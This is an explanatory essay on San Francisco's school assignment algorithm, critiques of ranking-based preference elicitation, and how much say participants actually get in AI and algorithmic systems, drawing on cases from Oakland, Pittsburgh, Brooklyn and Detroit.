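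### How San Francisco assigns school places

A family can rank as many of the district's 72 elementary schools as it likes. The district sets the priorities, which decide who gets in when a school has more applicants than places. Younger siblings of current pupils have priority, for example, and so do children from areas with the lowest average test scores. A lottery breaks ties.

The algorithm is a variant of top trading cycles, which lets children trade their priorities. Suppose Ann wants school X but has priority at school Y because her brother goes there, while Ben wants Y but has priority at X. The algorithm swaps their priorities, and both get their first choice.

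By that standard the system did fairly well. According to San Francisco Public Press' *As Parents Get More Choice, S.F. Schools Resegregate*, most families got their first choice and almost three quarters got one of their choices. The system was also meant to give the district diverse classrooms and fair access to good schools, but it achieved neither. Segregation increased after 2011, and children from disadvantaged groups remained concentrated in under-served schools. Robertson and Salehi point out that the schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice.

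### What a ranking leaves out

Robertson and Salehi reject three assumptions behind systems like this one: that each person has fixed preferences over the options, that these preferences express everything she needs and values, and that some way of combining them shows what is best for the group.

Interviews with parents in San Francisco showed that many had to work out their preferences from scratch by going on school tours and searching disorganised websites, which takes time that some parents don't have. Parents also relied on each other. White, well-off parents acknowledged that their peers strongly preferred a few schools they saw as the best, and these often had more white, well-off pupils. The kidney studies showed that answers can waver, but answers can also be steady and simply repeat what the neighbours think. Many parents who had struggled to make a list later defended it firmly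 as the best reflection of their child's interests.

A family's ranking of schools also reflects what is practical for it. Some parents had no car, and there were too few school bus routes. Suppose a district has two schools, Hill and Bay, with 50 places each, and 100 children, half from well-off families and half from poorer ones. Forty well-off families and ten poorer ones put Hill first, and the rest put Bay first. Every family can get its first choice, but twenty of the poorer families who chose Bay would have chosen Hill if a bus went there.

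| | Well-off children at Hill | Poorer children at Hill | First choices met |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bus | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| No bus, but priority for poorer children | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| Bus and priority for poorer children | 20 | 30 | 80 |

Priority alone changes nothing, because all ten poorer children who applied to Hill already got in. Similarly, in San Francisco, most of the children with priority because of where they lived got their first choice, but many still went to under-served schools. Twenty families miss the school they want with or without the bus. Adding the bus appears to make things worse because only then do the families rank that school first.

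Some requests can't be expressed as a ranking of existing schools. In 2017 the district's African American Parent Advisory Council objected that children had to leave their communities to reach good schools, where they might still face racism. It wanted the district to create strong programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources and protect local children's access to them.

### Are the rankings at fault, or the rules?

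The district can still pursue its goals through the rules that turn rankings into school places. In neighbouring Oakland, children who live near a school have top priority there. Rothstein, Umosen and Walters (2026), in *School Choice and Segregation*, found that rules making it easier for low-income children to get into schools they prefer in high-income neighbourhoods could dramatically reduce segregation without lowering the share of children offered a preferred school. So a good part of Oakland's segregation comes from its priority rule, a parameter that the district chose.

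San Francisco could also have reduced segregation while keeping citywide choice. *School choice in San Francisco* (Roth, 2026) quotes results from a study by Lo and colleagues, who used past applications to predict families' choices and simulated different policies, none of which was best on every goal. Limiting families to schools in their zone and reserving places for particular groups reduced the concentration of minority children in high-poverty schools and kept children close to home, but gave families less choice. Citywide choice with reserved places and priority by distance could reduce segregation further, but would make it harder for families to predict where their child would go.

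These results weaken the case against using rankings, but not the case against simply maximising how well those rankings are satisfied. A simulation based on past applications also has the same gaps as those applications. In the example, it would predict that only ten poorer families want Hill, because only ten applied before there was a bus.

Robertson and Salehi would also keep preferences. They suggest that families could weight features such as distance and language programmes instead of ranking schools. Families could also say what they prefer for the system's parameters, such as whether siblings or neighbours should come first, much as stakeholders did in Pittsburgh. The third suggestion is public deliberation, including about which features families should be able to weight. The first two suggestions still elicit preferences, so the objection is mostly to asking families only which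 school they want.

People need to see what a parameter does before they can judge it. In 2014 Matt Kasman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, showed the district simulations of a proposal to give local children priority over children from under-served areas. The simulations indicated that the change would hinder fair access, and policymakers rejected it. Robertson and Salehi would like families to have similar tools.

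### How the form of the question shapes the answer

In *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism*, Robertson, Albiston and colleagues drew on 27 interviews from 2020 and 2021 with parents and school or community staff in San Francisco and Oakland. They use "preference language" to mean the form in which people must state their preferences, such as a ranked list, a series of pairwise comparisons or a set of weights. They judge a preference language by how much people can express in it, how much time and effort it takes, and how far people's combined answers can achieve shared goals.

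A district that sees only rankings can misread them. If few poorer families apply to a well-funded school, officials may assume the families haven't heard of it and send leaflets, when the families actually need a bus to get there. The effort needed to rank schools and apply also varies greatly. A single mother in Oakland took a week-long class to learn how to do it. Some parents who had less formal education or had recently arrived didn't know they could apply to several schools. Until shortly before the study, San Francisco required parents to hand in their list in person.

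Parents who supported integration in principle still had to look after their own children. One parent in Oakland asked why she should accept an under-resourced school that other parents had refused. The application form gave parents no way to agree on a fairer arrangement that each would accept if the others did.

The study didn't ask the same people two forms of question, so it can't show how much the form affects their answers. The San Francisco parents were recruited through online parenting groups, and few came from marginalised families. Robertson and colleagues tried to correct this in Oakland by seeking out families of colour, low-income families and families with limited English.

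Their remedies partly conflict. Asking about shared goals as well as schools would let parents express more, but would take more of their time. A shorter menu of schools would save time and reduce the advantage of parents who can research all 72, but it might leave out the one a family needs. One-to-one help avoids that trade-off, but preferences appeal to organisations because they are cheap to collect from thousands of people, and individual help would remove much of that advantage.

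### What San Francisco did next

The San Francisco Unified School District consulted widely after the 2018 vote. Its *Timeline of New Student Assignment Policy* (2023) lists 11 committee meetings, 12 community workshops, four online information sessions and dozens of other conversations, along with simulations by Stanford researchers. In December 2020 the board adopted a zone system. Families would choose among 10 to 12 schools in their zone, and the district would try to give each school a mix of children from different kinds of neighbourhood.

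The zones have not come into use. *Designing School Choice for Diversity in the San Francisco Unified School District* (Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2021) gave the planned start as the 2023–24 school year, but the district later moved it to 2026–27. In May 2026 the local advocacy group GrowSF reported in *SFUSD Pushes Back Enrollment Overhaul* that no new system would start before 2028–29. Drawing the zones was also hard. Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer observe in *Optimization Meets Participation* that people often struggle to state preferences about zones before they have seen workable ones.

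On 13 October 2026 the board voted 5 to 2 for a different plan. Each child would get a place at a school near home, and families could apply elsewhere only for special options such as language programmes. Maxwell (2026), in *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*, reports that nearly 3,000 people had answered a district survey. Of these, 72% said an alternative that also let families apply to other schools with spare places would meet their needs, but only 48% said so of the plan the board chose.

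The survey doesn't show that the board was wrong, because it asked whether each plan would meet a family's own needs, and at least 20% must have said yes to both. Supporters on the board argued that open choice benefits families with time to navigate the system, while schools in poorer areas lose pupils. Robertson and Salehi make a similar argument, but the board used it to take choices away from families instead of giving them more ways to be heard. Parents at the meeting feared that the plan would hurt lower-income families and the city's south-east.

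Much depends on funding for schools in poorer areas. If they don't improve, assigning children by address will reproduce the city's housing segregation. SFUSD (2026) promises to invest in every neighbourhood, starting with the most under-served, roughly as the African American Parent Advisory Council asked nine years earlier. Boehm (2026), in *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery*, found that many families doubt the overhaul will work. The board will hold its final vote on 13 April 2027, so the system it voted to replace in 2018 is still in use.

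### How often do participants decide anything?

San Francisco at least put its parameters up for discussion. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, examined 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods, and found that this is rare:

| What the project did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Involved participants in the user interface | 80 |
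| Elicited preferences or values | 68 |
| Involved participants in order to shape the system's purpose and scope | 8 |
| Took input on the model, features, objective or thresholds | 8 |
| Involved community members from start to finish | 3 |
| Let participants rule out using AI | 0 |

Of the 68 projects that elicited preferences or values, 57 engaged with participants only once. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. Participants could nearly always comment on how a system explained its results, but could seldom influence its goals.

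The zero is weaker evidence against the field than it seems, because a project in which a community persuaded researchers to drop an AI system might never have produced a paper about designing one. But the sample includes only projects that used participatory methods, so it probably makes the field look better than it is in other respects.

Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors, many of whom had wanted to do more. They blamed deadlines, funding and managers' targets. One said "participatory" often meant two hours, but thought this was better than nothing. Another regretted that the team had started with the people easiest to contact and left out those the system was supposed to help. Some projects used stand-ins, such as actors playing patients or a company's own employees speaking for people with similar backgrounds.

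Delgado and colleagues argue that a little participation isn't always better than none. A token consultation can make a finished plan look legitimate and leave less room for a real one. They distinguish four increasing degrees of involvement: consulting people, including them, collaborating with them, and letting them own the process. They don't claim that every project should aim for ownership.

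*From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML* (Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues, 2023) surveys the literature, compares existing methods, and proposes ten axes for evaluating participation by people without technical training. Using several axes makes sense because a project can do well in one respect and badly in another. The Pittsburgh food study, for example, gave its participants unusual influence but included none of the pantries' clients.

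### Being asked, deciding and saying no

People often use the word "participation" for different kinds of power over a system. San Francisco's school district (SFUSD) asked families for their preferences in an autumn survey. The survey's introduction, *School Reorganization* (2026), told them that staff would report the answers to help the board give direction. The board kept that promise, but it was still free to choose the less popular plan.

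Robertson and colleagues note that Wikipedia's editors can specify and request the machine-learning models they want from ORES, the system that scores edits. Editors can therefore decide that a model is worth having and what it should detect, instead of rating options that someone else drew up. This gives them only part of the power, because someone still has to build and run the model.

Gilman's *Democratizing AI* describes how tenants in Brooklyn stopped a facial recognition system altogether. In 2019, the landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers announced that the system would replace their keys. The tenants worried that it was less accurate for women and people of colour, and that the landlord might use the data to evict them or share it with the police. They had no simple right to refuse, so they protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint, and after months of effort the landlord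 dropped the plan. A survey on how to trade off false matches against false rejections would have been useless to them, because every possible answer accepted facial recognition.

### Why people in Detroit wanted "legal teeth"

Farmers and growers in Detroit proposed formalising the power to refuse. For *Designing for Proactive Accountability*, Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026) worked with the city's food sovereignty movement, which wants communities rather than corporations to control how food is produced and distributed. The researchers had a grant to explore how technology could improve access to food. One of them visited 12 farms and gardens and spoke to 24 people, who mostly wanted money for programmes that already worked. The funder favoured technology, so the researchers instead asked how the community could hold developers to account.

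Three two-hour workshops included 25 participants, 17 of whom were Black. Participants discussed two imaginary data platforms and three real pilot projects, including a robot that composts food waste. One farmer complained that the robot's buttons, doors and buckets had taken up 40 minutes of her morning while she was trying to plant. Participants objected to developers who solved the wrong problem, kept control and could walk away once farmers had come to depend on the system. Most weren't against technology, and some liked the idea of weeding robots.

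Participants across all the workshops proposed cooperatives, which their members own and run democratically. If the farmers owned a data platform, for example, they could require anyone requesting the data to explain why they wanted it. Participants also wanted agreements with outside developers to have "legal teeth", so that residents could enforce them in a local court. They had little faith in community benefit agreements, in which a developer promises local benefits, because they thought residents couldn't enforce them.

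This is good evidence of what one politically active community wants, and of why a survey about a compost robot's settings would have missed it. The workshops didn't test cooperative governance of technology, so they don't show that it works well. Katzman and colleagues acknowledge that market pressure can push cooperatives to put profit first, and that members who don't know how to use the rules may leave decisions to managers or experts. The researchers also couldn't find a local organisation with the capacity to take on the work. People said it was necessary, but they were already overworked and underpaid.

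### The case for asking anyway

Preferences are much cheaper to collect than any of this. The Detroit researchers offered $100 for attending a workshop and $50 for completing a workbook, or about $3,450 for 25 people, not counting organisers' time. Paying $100 to everyone who answered San Francisco's survey would have cost almost $300,000. Some decisions are also too frequent to discuss. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that people can't vote 100 times a day on where resources should go, so it was necessary to use a model of their preferences instead.

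Other people can also check recorded preferences, as the Pittsburgh researchers did by testing their models on new answers. Lo and colleagues could use old applications to simulate policies that nobody had thought of when the families applied. Meeting minutes are much harder to reuse this way, and a facilitator's summary may reflect the facilitator's views. Critics of the San Francisco board can cite the 72% because the district asked a question whose answers could be counted.

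Robertson and Salehi accept that eliciting preferences can build trust when stakeholders have fairly equal power and resources, and they cite the Pittsburgh study as an example. They may concede too much. The charity's staff had by far the most votes in that study, and the setting looked fairly equal partly because the people who eat the food, who have the least power, weren't included. Shift workers deciding among themselves who gets a free Saturday would be a better example.

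Deliberation also excludes some people. Gilman notes that people who attend public hearings tend to be better off, while those with several jobs, odd hours or young children tend not to come. Officials can also hold a hearing for show when they have already made the decision. She still thinks participation is worthwhile, and cites research on environmental decisions in which it was associated, on average, with better and more legitimate results. Getting such results depends on running the process well, which includes starting early and paying for things like transport and childcare.

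San Francisco is inviting families to workshops on the details of its neighbourhood plan. SFUSD's *Neighborhood Schools Community Workshop Registration* offers snacks, childcare and interpretation at all of them, which should help some parents attend who couldn't otherwise. But the board has already chosen the plan's direction, so parents will be discussing how to carry it out.
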